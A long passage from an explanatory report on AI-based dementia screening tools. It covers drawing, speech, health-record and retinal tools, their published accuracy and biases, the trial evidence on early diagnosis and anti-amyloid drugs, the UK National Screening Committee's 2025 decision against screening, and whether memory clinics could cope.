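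Some tools instead estimate a healthy person's chance of developing dementia years later. *Discriminative performance of externally validated dementia risk prediction models* covers 36 studies that tested such models on population cohorts. Those studies count cases that begin after the study starts, whereas a screening test has to find people who already have dementia and don't know it.

### Drawing on a tablet

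PENSIEVE-AI, which Singapore General Hospital developed with a government technology agency, is a drawing test done on a tablet with a stylus. It has four tasks, including drawing shapes and a clock. Software scores the drawings and the stroke order, which a paper test does not record. According to Smart Nation's *Project Pensieve*, a Singapore government page, the test takes five minutes and volunteers can run it without special training.

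Singapore General Hospital's *SGH AI drawing app shows high accuracy in detecting pre-dementia* (2025) reports a study of nearly 1,800 people aged 65 and over. The app was 93% accurate at detecting pre-dementia, the hospital's term for mild cognitive impairment, and the hospital said this matched one or two hours of detailed testing. The reference standard was good, because participants had a comprehensive assessment and three dementia specialists then agreed on whether each had normal cognition, mild cognitive impairment or dementia (Lim, Xin and colleagues, *Determinants of Medical Help–Seeking Behavior Following Case Finding of Early Cognitive Impairment*, 2026).

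The 93% accuracy figure is hard to interpret because the hospital's announcement gives no sensitivity or specificity. About 1 in 8 older Singaporeans has pre-dementia and 1 in 11 has dementia, so a test that declared everyone unimpaired would be correct for about 78% of them. Researchers also sometimes use "accuracy" loosely to mean the AUC. If the 93% is an AUC, it would fit a test with about 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity. At Singapore's rates of impairment, about six in ten of that test's positive results would be correct, counting pre-dementia as well as dementia.

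The participants were not a cross-section of older people. *An Ultra-Brief Informant Questionnaire for Case Finding of Cognitive Impairment*, from the same project, says they had to have diabetes, high blood pressure or high blood lipids, be able to follow instructions in English or Mandarin, and have a relative or friend who knew them well. The health conditions are common at that age, so requiring one probably matters little. Requiring a relative or friend matters more, because it left out isolated people, who may be the least likely to get a diagnosis in the usual way.

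The Straits Times' *AI-powered app accurately identifies pre-dementia seniors, to be available in 2026* (2025) reported plans to offer the test on tablets at community sites. The developers kept it off smartphones so that people could not learn to draw the images by rote. A programme that repeated the test every year or two would need to check whether people were learning the images that way.

Many studies of drawing software use a weaker design. Sur Ünal, Karabaş and colleagues (2026), in *Validation of an artificial intelligence-based drawing platform against the Clock Drawing Test*, recruited 111 people and compared the 55 already diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease with healthy volunteers. Because of the spectrum effect, such a study probably overstates how accurate the software would be in the community.

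### Listening to speech

As dementia develops, people tend to speak more slowly, pause and repeat themselves more, and use fewer nouns and more pronouns, according to *Evaluating Spoken Language as a Biomarker for Automated Screening of Cognitive Impairment* (2025). Software can measure these changes in a recording made at home.

The leading British tool is CognoMemory, formerly CognoSpeak, from the University of Sheffield. A virtual agent on a screen asks 14 questions in a fixed order. The person answers memory questions, lists words, describes a picture and reads aloud. Speech recognition software transcribes the answers, and a model trained on labelled recordings sorts speakers into healthy, mild impairment and dementia groups.

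Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026), in *Improved automatic speech-based cognitive assessment using neuropsychologically calibrated diagnostic labels*, tested the latest version on 150 people recruited through clinics, of whom 23 had dementia, 50 had mild cognitive impairment and 77 were healthy. They reported F1 scores of 0.83 for separating impaired from healthy people and 0.66 for sorting people into the three groups. The F1 score combines sensitivity and positive predictive value on a scale from 0 to 1.

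An F1 score of 0.83 would fit a test with 83% sensitivity and 84% specificity, although other pairs would also produce it. Almost half of the people in this test were impaired. In the community, where the figure might be 20%, only 56% of the same test's positive results would be correct and its F1 score would fall to 0.67. The sample also included only 23 people with dementia. If the software had found 19 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly lie between 63% and 93%. Those 23 people were on average nine years older than the healthy ones, so the software may have detected signs of age as well as disease.

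The most useful finding was that better training labels helped more than changing the model did. Of the 115 people in the training set labelled as having dementia or mild cognitive impairment, only 27 came through clinics. The others had reported their own diagnoses, which could be out of date or wrong. When Pahar and colleagues replaced doubtful labels with labels based on memory scores, the F1 score for the two-way task rose from 0.70 to 0.83. Recruiting thousands more volunteers online would therefore improve the tool less than giving a few hundred people a proper diagnosis.

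### Scores from health records

A record-based tool needs nothing from the patient. It uses past diagnoses, prescriptions, appointments and sometimes doctors' notes to calculate how closely a patient's records resemble those of people with dementia. If the score is above a cutoff chosen by the health service, staff contact the patient or alert the doctor.

The American tool eRADAR uses symptoms linked to dementia, patterns of health service use and known risk factors. According to *Patient and caregiver perspectives on a tool to increase recognition*, its developers built it on a long-running research cohort whose members had regular cognitive assessments whether or not anyone suspected a problem. This is a considerable advantage because a model trained on ordinary records learns which patients doctors diagnose, and will tend to miss the patients they overlook.

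Barnes, Karliner and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Targeted Dementia Screening of High‐Risk Patients in Primary Care*, report an AUC of 0.79 to 0.84 for eRADAR. They also tried it on patients aged 65 and over with no recorded dementia in two health systems, one in Washington State and one in San Francisco. Staff offered a "brain health" visit to some of the patients with the highest scores, generally the top 15%, and about 30% of those invited came. Of the patients who came, 17% in Washington and 21% in San Francisco had possible dementia, and just under a third at each site had mild cognitive impairment.

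For every 1,000 high-scoring patients invited, staff would find about 50 to 65 with possible dementia. That is a much higher rate than testing everyone would find, but the results are preliminary, and "possible dementia" was based on a short assessment, not a full diagnosis. Nobody assessed the patients with lower scores, so the number of cases the tool missed is unknown. Older, Black and Asian patients, and Spanish speakers in San Francisco, were 52% to 74% less likely to complete a visit than the younger or white patients they were compared with.

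The passive digital marker, developed in Indiana, uses machine learning on the same kind of data. Boustani, Ben Miled and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Detection of Dementia in Primary Care*, reported that it had a sensitivity of 76% and a specificity of 80%. In the earlier cohort of 100,000 people over 65, it would flag 1,900 people with dementia and 19,500 without it, so 9% of its positive results would be correct.

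Their trial, which covered 5,325 patients at nine health centres in low-income parts of Indianapolis, allows a check of those figures. In the centres that combined the marker with an online questionnaire, 1,825 patients left the questionnaire unanswered. Within a year, doctors diagnosed dementia or mild cognitive impairment in 159 of the 663 whom the marker had flagged and 131 of the other 1,162. Measured against those diagnoses, the marker had a sensitivity of 55% and a specificity of 67%. This check is crude because the marker was built for dementia, the doctors could see its results, and many patients never had a cognitive assessment.

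Showing doctors the marker alone did not increase the share of patients diagnosed, which was 10.3%, compared with 12.4% under usual care. When clinics also used the questionnaire, the share was 15.4%, but only a fifth of patients completed it. No clinic used the questionnaire alone, so the marker's contribution to that result is unknown. In *Passive digital markers (PDMs) for Early Detection of ADRD*, Boustani, Prince and colleagues (2025) tested a newer version against a better reference standard, specialists' diagnoses of 204 primary care patients, and found a modest AUC of 0.75 to 0.77. A test with an AUC of 0.77 could have about 70% sensitivity and 70% specificity.

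Any tool that relies on medical records is limited to what somebody noticed and wrote down. *An Electronic Health Record Algorithm's Performance to Identify Cognitive Impairment* describes a simple list of diagnosis codes and dementia drugs that found 60% of the patients whom researchers judged impaired after carefully reading their notes. In another American study, tabulated in *Measuring mild cognitive impairment using routinely collected health‐care data*, a set of codes found only 17% of the people identified as impaired by testing their cognition or asking someone who knew them. The patients and codes differed, but much of the gap must come from people whose impairment never reached the record, who are the people screening is meant to find.

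### Retinal photographs, brain scans and wearables

The retina is an outgrowth of the brain, so its vessels and nerve fibres may reflect the brain's health. RetiPhenoAge, from the National University of Singapore, uses deep learning to estimate the retina's "biological age" from a photograph. According to ICT&health's *AI-driven retinal scan predicts early risk of dementia* (2025), it can predict the risk of cognitive decline and dementia. That does not make it a test for dementia a person already has.

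A measure can be linked to dementia risk and still be a poor screening test. Suppose software flags a quarter of older people, and undiagnosed dementia is twice as common among those it flags as among those it doesn't. It would find only 40% of the cases while also flagging about a quarter of the people without dementia. Diabetic eye screening already collects the photographs, which would lower the cost of testing but would not make it more accurate.

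Software for brain scans usually measures the volume of regions such as the hippocampus, which is important for memory and often shrinks early in Alzheimer's disease. It compares the result with scans of people of a similar age, or learns patterns from labelled scans. The hippocampus also shrinks in healthy ageing, so its volume overlaps between people with Alzheimer's and healthy older people. A scan is usually one of the follow-up tests, and scanning every older person would make the most expensive part of the diagnosis the first step. The UK National Screening Committee included brain imaging in its search for screening tests, but its summary of their accuracy describes no test that relies on a scan.

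Developers are also trying signals that people produce without taking a test. *Passive digital health technologies for Alzheimer's disease screening and diagnosis* (Matias, Prociów and colleagues, 2026) found 30 studies of devices such as wrist-worn movement sensors, and half of the studies had 87 participants or fewer. *Low-burden AI approach for cross-national early identification of cognitive impairment* (Gao, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) looked for signs of impairment in how older adults fill in surveys.

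### Blood tests are not AI

Blood tests for Alzheimer's disease, which news reports often mention alongside AI, measure proteins and can work without machine learning. The American regulator has authorised one, though Boustani and colleagues point out that no equivalent markers exist for other causes of dementia. Protein tests also don't show whether someone has dementia, since many people with abnormal amyloid think normally. The UK National Screening Committee's *Consultation opens on population screening for dementia* (2025) describes research on these tests as at an early stage.

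### Compared with pencil and paper

The committee's evidence map included 45 studies of screening test accuracy, 19 of them systematic reviews. One review of 30 primary care studies favoured the Montreal Cognitive Assessment (MoCA) for mild cognitive impairment and Addenbrooke's Cognitive Examination for dementia.

| Tool | Who was tested | Condition sought | Published result |
|---|---|---|---|
| PENSIEVE-AI | Nearly 1,800 people in the community | Pre-dementia | "Accuracy" 93% |
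| CognoMemory | 150 people recruited through clinics | Mild impairment or dementia | F1 score 0.83 |
| eRADAR | American patients with no recorded dementia | Undiagnosed dementia | AUC 0.79–0.84 |
| Passive digital marker, newer version | 204 primary care patients | Dementia | AUC 0.75–0.77 |
| MoCA | Primary care patients | Mild impairment | Sensitivity 81–97%, specificity 60–86% |
| Addenbrooke's | Primary care patients | Dementia | Sensitivity 79–100%, specificity 86% |
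| MMSE | Pooled studies | Dementia | Sensitivity 89%, specificity 89% |

The MoCA figures are for mild impairment, but they are often quoted as if they applied to dementia, which is easier to detect. If 1 in 8 people tested had mild impairment, and the test's sensitivity and specificity were both at the top of their ranges, half of its positive results would be correct.

Paper tests have been studied for longer, but the evidence for them is not strong. A review from Cochrane, which publishes systematic reviews of medical evidence, found four studies of the Mini-Cog in primary care, with 1,517 participants. Specificity ranged from 27% to 85%. The reviewers judged the evidence insufficient to recommend the test in primary care, and a second Cochrane review reached a similar conclusion for community settings. A third Cochrane review, on a questionnaire for relatives, found only three studies,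 all from specialist centres.

A health service can't use these results to rank the AI tools against the paper ones, because the studies used different measures on different people. A fair comparison would give both tests to the same participants. On present evidence, the most likely advantage of AI is saving staff time, since the record-based tools need no appointment and PENSIEVE-AI needs no trained tester. No tool in the table has been shown to produce fewer false positives than the MMSE in a British population.

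The map's coverage of AI is incomplete. Its searches ended in 2024, before most of the results above appeared, and it listed reviews of digital tools without describing their findings. It also covered only the UK and countries classed as comparable. Singapore was not among them, so a later map with the same rules would leave out PENSIEVE-AI.

### Education, language, hearing and depression

Many things besides dementia affect how well someone does on a cognitive test on a given day. For AI tests, the best evidence concerns language. For *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers*, Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues (2026) recruited 202 healthy people from Somali, Chinese and South Asian communities in Sheffield and Bradford, all of whom spoke English as an additional language. CognoMemory's models wrongly classed 28% to 37% of them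 as impaired, compared with 12% to 16% of healthy people who spoke only English.

The transcripts were about equally accurate for both groups, so speech recognition does not explain the gap. The models seem to have learned to treat certain ways of speaking English as signs of decline. The errors were worst in the memory, word-listing and reading tasks, and training on an older public collection of recordings made the bias worse.

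The true problem could be larger. The multilingual groups had average ages between 41 and 56, well below the age at which anyone would screen for dementia. Every multilingual person with cognitive impairment whom the team approached lacked the English to complete the test, so nobody knows how many cases it would miss in these communities. The Sheffield team left multilingual speakers out of its later accuracy study because current systems are not reliable enough for them. That was reasonable for research, but the better accuracy figure therefore does not apply to people who may face the most obstacles to a diagnosis.

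Drawing avoids some of this, and Singapore General Hospital says its test suits people regardless of education and language. The claim is only partly convincing, because one of the tasks is to draw a clock. Adhikari, Dev and Borson (2021), in *Modifying the Mini-Cog to Screen for Cognitive Impairment in Nonliterate Individuals*, note that this takes basic literacy and familiarity with clock faces. Someone who has rarely held a pen may also find a stylus awkward.

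Poor hearing can lower the score on any spoken test, and depression can slow speech and lengthen pauses, which speech software treats as signs of decline. Researchers often exclude the people most likely to be affected by such errors, although a national programme would invite them. The Sheffield team excluded people with severe depression from its community groups, and the Indianapolis trial excluded anyone with a serious mental illness.

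Record-based tools don't require a test that hearing or schooling could affect, but they favour patients who see doctors often. The Indianapolis trial required at least three years of electronic records, which excluded recent arrivals. A single cut-off can also work differently across groups. In San Francisco, the eRADAR team selected the top 20% of Black patients by risk score, instead of the top 15%, to keep sensitivity equal across groups. This finds more cases among Black patients but also produces more false positives.

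### No sharp boundary

Researchers use different cut-offs for mild cognitive impairment. About 7% of healthy people score below the cut-off of 1.5 standard deviations on any one test, but about 16% score below the cut-off of 1 standard deviation that some researchers use. The choice can therefore more than double the number of "cases" before any software is involved.

eRADAR's accuracy depends on which condition counts as a correct result. Of the people who came for a visit, about half had at least mild impairment and about a fifth had possible dementia. The speech software scored lower when sorting people into three groups than into two for a similar reason, as the middle group overlaps with the other two.

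People's concerns about their own memory or thinking do not show whether they have dementia. In *Large Language Model–Based Identification of Subjective Cognitive Decline in Electronic Health Records*, language models searched the notes of 15,750 Americans aged 65 and over who had just scored normally on a cognitive test. In the year before the test, 13.8% had a recorded concern about their memory or thinking. Some may be in the earliest stage of dementia, while others may be anxious, depressed or simply ageing. The models found the recorded concerns with 95.7% sensitivity and 98.5% specificity, but these figures measure how accurately they read notes, not how accurately they detect dementia.

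### Is any of these a validated test?

The UK NSC's criterion 4 asks for a validated test, and no AI tool yet meets it for older people in the UK who have not sought help. Criterion 5, which asks for an agreed cut-off, is further from being met because researchers have not yet measured how any tool's scores are distributed across that population.

PENSIEVE-AI comes closest because it is simple, its developers tested it on people in the community, and specialists assessed those who took part. This is arguably better evidence than many paper tests had when doctors began using them. But it comes from one country and from the team that built the tool, and it covers mild impairment as well as dementia. Retinal software that did well in London ranked differently in Tanzania, and a cognitive test can go wrong in more ways when used in a new country because schooling and language directly affect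 the score.

If the record-based tools were the first step of a targeted programme, they would need to be accurate enough only in combination with a second test. Researchers would also need to assess some of the people the first step passed over. CognoMemory may be useful sooner in memory clinics, where staff already know a patient has a problem and can allow for the person's first language.

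## Would finding dementia earlier do more good than harm?

Nobody has yet shown that screening for dementia improves the lives of the people it finds or of their families. Two randomised trials in Indiana tested this and found no clear benefit and no clear harm. People who favour earlier detection argue that many people with dementia have no diagnosis, that a diagnosis brings support and gives families time to plan, that some causes of memory loss are treatable, and that new drugs work only in the early stages. These claims are all at least partly true, but nearly all the evidence for them comes from people whose symptoms somebody had already noticed, and the measured benefits are small.

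### People without a diagnosis

About a third of people with dementia in England have no diagnosis. In the United States, where an estimated 6.7 million older people have dementia, about half are undiagnosed, according to *Increasing Dementia Detection in Health Care Systems* (Dublin, Barnes and Ling, 2024).

A screening test helps people with dementia only if they go on to an assessment, and many refuse one. In the CHOICE trial (Fowler, Perkins and colleagues, *Risks and benefits of screening for dementia in primary care*, 2020), researchers gave short memory tests to patients aged 65 and over and offered a full assessment to anyone who tested positive. Of those who tested positive, 66% refused the assessment, according to the US Preventive Services Task Force's *Cognitive Impairment in Older Adults* (2020). If people with dementia refuse as often as others who test positive, a test that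 flags 85 of every 100 people with dementia would lead to an assessment for only 29.

Surveys suggest more enthusiasm. The UK National Screening Committee's *Evidence Map on Population Screening for Dementia* (2025), which reprints responses to its consultation, includes figures from a survey of 2,530 UK adults by the charity Alzheimer's Research UK. In the survey, 89% said they would probably seek a formal diagnosis of dementia and 87% would take a test before they had symptoms. But only 53% would take the test whatever treatments were available. The others first wanted an effective treatment or a way to prevent the disease. Even the 53% may be too high, since people were guessing how they would feel about a result they didn't have. A GP who responded to the consultation wrote that some patients do not want the diagnosis because they find it stigmatising.

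### Support for patients and carers

A diagnosis can lead to a specialist nurse, training for relatives and help in claiming benefits. For this reason, Dementia UK, a charity that supports specialist dementia nurses, told the committee that screening should not be ruled out mainly because of a lack of drugs that slow the disease. The objection is fair, because a programme could meet criterion 9 (better outcomes from earlier treatment) with good support instead of a drug.

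The measured benefits are modest, though. The USPSTF pooled nine trials of training and information for carers and found that carers' burden fell by 2.5 points on an 88-point scale. In eight trials of case management, in which a professional coordinates the patient's care, it fell by about 3.5 to 4 points. Most of these trials involved people with moderate dementia. Screening would mostly find people at an earlier stage, whose relatives may not yet have much burden to relieve.

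More recent trials are no more encouraging. D-CARE enrolled 2,176 people with dementia and their carers. It compared usual care with two support programmes, one run by health systems and one by community organisations. Neither programme reduced patients' behavioural symptoms or carers' strain, depression or distress, according to UCLA Health's *D-CARE study finds caregiver satisfaction higher with dementia care programs*, though carers in the programmes became more confident and satisfied with the care. *The MOMANT study, a caregiver support programme with activities at home* found no significant effect on carers' quality of life after three or six months.

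These results are a poor guide to the value of a diagnosis, because everyone in D-CARE already had one. The trial compared better support with ordinary support. Someone with no diagnosis may be getting no support, so they could gain more, but only if support is available. A geriatrician told the committee that people often get no support until there is a crisis.

### Time to plan

Earlier diagnosis can help people plan because, in England, they can appoint someone to manage their money or medical decisions only while they have the mental capacity to do so. If the diagnosis comes too late, the family may have to apply to a court instead.

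However, screening did not lead to more planning in the trials that checked. Fowler and colleagues found no difference in advance care planning between screened and unscreened patients after a year. In the other Indiana trial, screening did not leave relatives better prepared to become carers. The GP who wrote about stigma suggested the simpler step of talking to all older patients about wills, powers of attorney and care at the end of life. This needs no test and would also help people who lose capacity for other reasons, such as a stroke.

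### Reversible causes

Depression, an underactive thyroid, vitamin B12 deficiency and the side effects of medicines can all impair memory, and assessments sometimes find them. But doctors manage to reverse the cause in fewer than one in a hundred people with established dementia. The people most likely to gain are those whose poor test result had an explanation other than dementia. They count as false positives in accuracy figures, even though finding the other cause benefits them.

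The size of the benefit is unknown. The USPSTF listed treatable causes among the reasons to look for impairment early, but noted that no trial had clearly demonstrated any of the potential benefits. Doctors can check for most treatable causes, as they can for depression, without a dementia test.

### What lecanemab and donanemab do

Lecanemab and donanemab are antibodies that clear amyloid from the brain. Patients receive infusions of lecanemab every two weeks at first and of donanemab every four weeks. Each drug had one large trial in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia caused by Alzheimer's disease. The main figures below come from an 18-point scale on which higher scores mean worse memory and daily functioning.

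| | Lecanemab (Clarity AD) | Donanemab (TRAILBLAZER-ALZ 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 1,795 | 1,736 |
| Average worsening in about 18 months, drug / placebo | 1.21 / 1.66 points | 1.72 / 2.42 points |
| Difference | 0.45 points | 0.70 points |
| Brain swelling on scans, drug / placebo | 12.6% / 1.7% | 24.0% / 2.1% |
| Brain bleeding on scans, mostly tiny, drug / placebo | 17.3% / 9.0% | 31.4% / 13.6% |

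Patients still got worse, but 27% more slowly on lecanemab and 29% more slowly on donanemab than on placebo. Most of those with brain swelling or bleeding had no symptoms, but a few became seriously ill, and the donanemab investigators linked three deaths to the drug. Patients therefore need repeated MRI scans in the first months of treatment.

Specialists disagree about whether the benefit is large enough to matter. A patient usually has to change by about one or two points on this scale before the difference is obvious, and the average effect of both drugs is smaller than that. Some people may gain more than the average, however. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides what the NHS in England should fund, concluded that the drugs delay the move from mild to moderate disease by four to six months. In its response to NICE's committee, the Alzheimer's Society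 pointed out that the committee had accepted that any slowing would mean something to patients.

The benefit may also grow with time. The Royal College of General Practitioners told the committee that after three years on lecanemab, patients were 0.95 points better than expected. This is weaker evidence than the trial result, because the researchers compared patients with a forecast of their decline rather than a placebo group.

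### Who could have the drugs

To receive anti-amyloid drugs, patients must have early disease, and a scan or spinal fluid test must confirm that they have amyloid. The British and European licences exclude people with two copies of the APOE4 gene variant, who have the highest risk of brain swelling and bleeding from the drugs. Doctors also generally avoid prescribing them to people who take anticoagulants.

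Suppose a programme diagnosed 1,000 people with dementia, of whom 600 had Alzheimer's disease, 300 of them still at the mild stage. If a gene variant, a medicine or a scan result ruled out treatment for 100 of those 300, the other 200 could have one of the drugs. At the trial's rate, about 25 of the 200 would have brain swelling if they took lecanemab. These proportions are guesses, and the programme would also find people with mild cognitive impairment, some of whom would be eligible. But the drugs could benefit only a minority of the people whom screening diagnosed with dementia.

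Neither trial recruited people through population screening. People found by screening may have slower disease or be older and frailer than trial volunteers. Researchers are also testing lecanemab (in the AHEAD 3-45 trial) and similar drugs in people who have amyloid but no symptoms. If one of these drugs delayed dementia by several years, the case for screening would be much stronger, but the test would have to detect amyloid rather than poor memory.

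### Regulators and payers

American regulators approved lecanemab in 2023 and donanemab in 2024, British regulators licensed both in 2024, and the European Commission authorised both in 2025. These regulators judged that the drugs' benefits outweigh their risks for eligible patients. Several health services have nonetheless decided that the benefits don't justify the cost of the drugs, infusions and scans.

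NICE rejected both drugs in its final draft guidance in 2025, judging their benefits too small to justify the cost. The manufacturers, Eisai and Lilly, challenged the decision, and by July 2026 they were in talks with NICE after its committees had met for the fourth time (Marshall, 2026, *Pharmaceutical companies in talks with NICE about access to Alzheimer's drugs*). In November the NHS was still not routinely paying for either drug outside trials (BriefTea, *David Cameron Demands NHS Ends Dementia Drug Block*). Spain's drug-pricing commission dismissed the companies' objections in October and kept both drugs out of public funding (Redacción Médica, 2026, *Sanidad mantiene su rechazo a financiar los fármacos para el alzhéimer*). In the United States, Medicare, the public insurer for older people, agreed in 2023 to cover such drugs if doctors entered their patients in a registry.

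Someone in England whose early Alzheimer's disease was found through screening in 2026 would therefore have to pay privately or join a trial to get a drug for that stage of the disease.

### Preventing dementia

Alzheimer's Research UK also told the committee that action on 14 risk factors could prevent or delay up to 45% of dementia cases worldwide. The list, from a commission set up by *The Lancet*, includes hearing loss, high blood pressure, smoking and physical inactivity. The 45% is an upper limit that could be reached only if each factor causes dementia and health services and governments could remove all of them.

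Prevention is a weak argument for dementia screening, because much of it comes too late for people who already have the disease. The USPSTF found 29 trials of other medicines and supplements, including blood pressure drugs and statins, in people with mild cognitive impairment or mild to moderate dementia. None of these treatments improved overall cognition or physical function.

Scores that estimate a healthy person's future risk of dementia fit prevention better. Alzheimer's Research UK suggested adding one to the NHS Health Check, which people aged 40 to 74 can have every five years, but said that the models still needed testing in diverse populations. A researcher who has reviewed the models told the committee that none was accurate enough to use across a population. People with high blood pressure should already be getting treatment, so a risk score would have to persuade people to do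 more than they do on current advice. The Royal College of General Practitioners cited a Finnish programme of lifestyle changes whose benefits lasted 11 years, particularly among participants who kept to it. Their better results may not be entirely due to the programme, since people who stick to one tend to be healthier in other ways.

### Trials of detection itself

Four randomised trials have tested what happens when clinics look for dementia more actively:

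| Trial | Who took part | What researchers mainly measured | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CHOICE, Indiana | 4,005 patients aged 65 or over | Patients' quality of life, depression and anxiety | No difference |
| Family trial, Indiana | 1,808 pairs of a patient and a relative | Relatives' quality of life and mood | No difference over two years |
| Record marker and questionnaire, Indianapolis | 5,325 patients | New diagnoses within a year | 15.4%, against 12.4% with usual care |
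| Short memory test, the Bronx | Patients with memory complaints | Diagnoses, tests, prescriptions and referrals | Odds of improved care 3.4 times as high |

The two Indiana trials measured patients' health. In CHOICE, Fowler and colleagues randomly assigned 2,008 patients to screening and 1,997 to no screening between 2012 and 2016. A month later, depression scores differed between the groups by 0.23 of a point on a 27-point scale, and anxiety scores by less than a tenth of a point. Screened patients used no more or less health care over the year than unscreened patients. They had no fewer emergency visits or hospital stays, according to Regenstrief Institute's *First randomized clinical trial found no harms from dementia screening* (2020).

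CHOICE is weak evidence that screening has no benefit. Besides the many refusals, 42% of the quality-of-life data at 12 months were missing. Even with complete data, the trial would have been unlikely to detect a benefit, because so few of the people screened could have gained anything. Suppose 5% of participants had undiagnosed dementia and a third of them accepted an assessment. If each of those people had a large gain in quality of life, half a standard deviation, the average for the whole group would rise by only about 0.008 standard deviations. A trial would need more than 200,000 people in each group to detect so small a rise. For the same reason, CHOICE cannot rule out the possibility that screening seriously harms a few people.

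Indiana University School of Medicine's *Study sheds new light on impact of Alzheimer's screening for caregivers* (2026) reports that screening in the family trial had no effect on relatives' quality of life, anxiety or depression, or on how well prepared they felt to be carers. Nicole Fowler, who led both Indiana trials, argued that "screening alone is not the same as early diagnosis" and that relatives benefit when a test leads to assessment, treatment and continuing support. This is plausible, but the researchers had planned to refer patients who tested positive in one of the screened groups to a dementia care programme. A national service would have to be better than a research team at persuading people to accept such a referral.

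In the Indianapolis trial, clinics that combined a record-based AI marker with a short online questionnaire tested and diagnosed more patients. In those clinics, 36.7% of patients had tests that could be part of a dementia assessment, compared with 29.0% under usual care. About 30 more patients per 1,000 received a diagnosis, which included mild cognitive impairment. Boustani and colleagues acknowledged that doctors may have ordered some of the blood tests and scans for other reasons. They did not measure whether the additional patients diagnosed were better off for knowing.

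Diagnosis rates are also hard to compare between trials. In CHOICE, doctors recorded a new diagnosis in 3.4% of screened patients and 3.1% of the others. The rate under usual care in Indianapolis was 12.4%. Differences in the patients and in the definition of a case probably explain more of this gap than how well doctors looked for cases. The Bronx trial's result is stronger, but its patients had already complained about their memory, so it tested better diagnosis rather than screening.

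### Harms of an early diagnosis

CHOICE is somewhat reassuring about the anxiety that a test causes, but the evidence on the effects of a diagnosis is mixed. The USPSTF cited some studies in which people who knew of their impairment had more stress and depression and a lower quality of life, and others that found no such link. People who know their diagnosis may also have worse symptoms, which could explain why some studies found a link.

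Stigma is harder to measure. The researchers who planned the Bronx trial warned that patients might feel shame or anxiety during a memory test, and that the risk of stigma was unknown (*Improving Early Dementia Detection Among Diverse Older Adults With Cognitive Concerns*). In the Alzheimer's Research UK survey, 7% of the people who were unlikely to seek a diagnosis said the stigma was too great. They are a small share of all respondents, but a screening programme would invite them too.

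Some consequences are legal or financial. In Great Britain, drivers with a dementia diagnosis must tell the licensing agency, which may let them continue, often with a yearly review, or withdraw the licence. Losing the licence can end independent life for someone in a village without buses, but it may also prevent a crash, so earlier diagnosis can benefit other road users. American long-term care insurers usually turn down applicants who already have dementia, and British travellers with a diagnosis may pay more for travel insurance.

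These losses would come eventually with any diagnosis, but screening brings them forward. Someone who learns of the disease three years sooner may have three more years of restrictions and of being treated as a person with dementia. People would disagree about whether the extra years of support and planning are worth this.

### The UK NSC's decision and the responses to it

In November 2025, the UK National Screening Committee recommended against population screening for dementia, for two main reasons. There was no accurate and reliable test, so it was unclear whether early detection would help anyone, and so little treatment was available that a programme might well do more harm than good. Of the 51 treatment studies in its evidence map, only six involved people without symptoms, and none followed people with mild cognitive impairment found through population screening. This is the most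 important gap in the evidence for criterion 9. In its 2019 review, the committee had raised similar doubts and noted that few Americans with a positive result accepted further tests.

Most of the 16 responses to the consultation agreed with the recommendation. The Alzheimer's Society, which campaigns for better diagnosis, wrote that the evidence did not meet the requirement for randomised trials. Even the Dementia Industry Group, whose members include Eisai and Lilly, accepted that the evidence did not support screening, though it asked for another review in 18 months instead of three years.

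The committee's summary slightly overstates this agreement. It lists Dementia UK among the organisations that "fully endorsed" the recommendation, but the charity wrote only that it understood the committee's caution, and it asked for targeted screening of high-risk groups "immediately". The Association of British Neurologists also objected that the report ignored groups in which dementia is common. It said dementia affects about 20% of people one year after a stroke and 70% of people in care homes.

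The case for finding dementia early is perhaps strongest for people with Down's syndrome. Almost 90% of them are diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease by the age of 65, and relatives and doctors often put the early signs down to the learning disability. Standard memory tests don't work for them, so guidelines recommend recording each person's abilities in early adulthood and checking for later decline. Shahid Zaman, a Cambridge psychiatrist who responded for a specialist medical group, did not regard this as screening and agreed with the committee's conclusions. The committee replied that its review covered only the general population.

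### The American position

The USPSTF concluded in 2020 that the evidence was insufficient to weigh the benefits and harms of screening people aged 65 and over who have no recognised symptoms. It stressed that it was not recommending for or against screening. The UK committee had much the same evidence but decided against screening, because its rules put the burden of proof on those who propose a programme.

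The task force is updating its 2020 statement on dementia, which still stands, and published its final plan for the research in June 2025 (USPSTF, *Final Research Plan*, 2025). Progress since then has been slow for reasons unrelated to dementia. The government cancelled meetings, and in September 2026 the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., appointed eight new members to the 16-member panel (Reuters, *US Health Secretary Kennedy Jr. adds eight new members*, 2026). In November the task force took up recommendations for the first time since March 2025, on cervical cancer, alcohol and depression around childbirth (AcademyHealth, *The USPSTF Defended Its Purpose. The Fight Is Around It*, 2026). Most American insurers must pay in full for services that the task force recommends, so a positive grade for dementia screening would matter a great deal.

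American policy on detecting dementia has moved ahead of the evidence. Since 2011, Medicare's yearly wellness visit has included a check for cognitive impairment, which doctors can do by observing the patient and asking relatives, with or without a formal test. Detection is also one of the main aims of the national plan on Alzheimer's disease.

### Earlier diagnosis without screening

British politicians are under pressure to speed up dementia diagnosis. In September 2026 campaigners urged the prime minister, Andy Burnham, whose father had just died of Alzheimer's disease, to make "cancer-style" reforms to dementia care, according to pharmaphorum's *UK needs 'clearer path for dementia diagnosis and treatment'* (2026). Two months later the former prime minister David Cameron joined 48 specialists and former health ministers in asking for a dedicated fund for dementia drugs and a maximum 18-week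 wait for a diagnosis.

A shorter wait for assessment would help people who have already gone to a doctor with a problem, and for whom a positive result is more likely to be right. Because a health service can carry out only a limited number of assessments, it has good reason to see these patients before it looks for dementia in people who have not sought help.

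## Can health services cope with the follow-up tests?

If national dementia screening had the accuracy assumed earlier, memory clinics in England could not cope with the follow-up tests. Screening the older people in one typical clinic's area would produce as many referrals as that clinic usually receives in about 17 years. Diabetic eye services could cope better because a human grader can check a positive result in minutes, but a small rise in hospital referrals would still lengthen an already long queue.

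### Why the clinics have to come first

Wilson and Jungner required facilities for diagnosis and treatment to exist before screening began, because a person found to need treatment must be able to get it. They wrote that this matters more in larger schemes. In a national cervical screening programme, for example, much of the planning should go into the services that diagnose and treat women with positive tests. They also expected screening to create extra work, which may not fall quickly. Screening San Francisco dockers in 1951 led to new diagnoses in 19%, and repeating it ten years later led to new diagnoses in 14%.

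When a test needs a skilled person's time, the number of testers limits how many people get a positive result. Retinal software typically returns a result in under ten seconds, according to Macdonald and colleagues, so the limit becomes the number of staff who can act on positive results.

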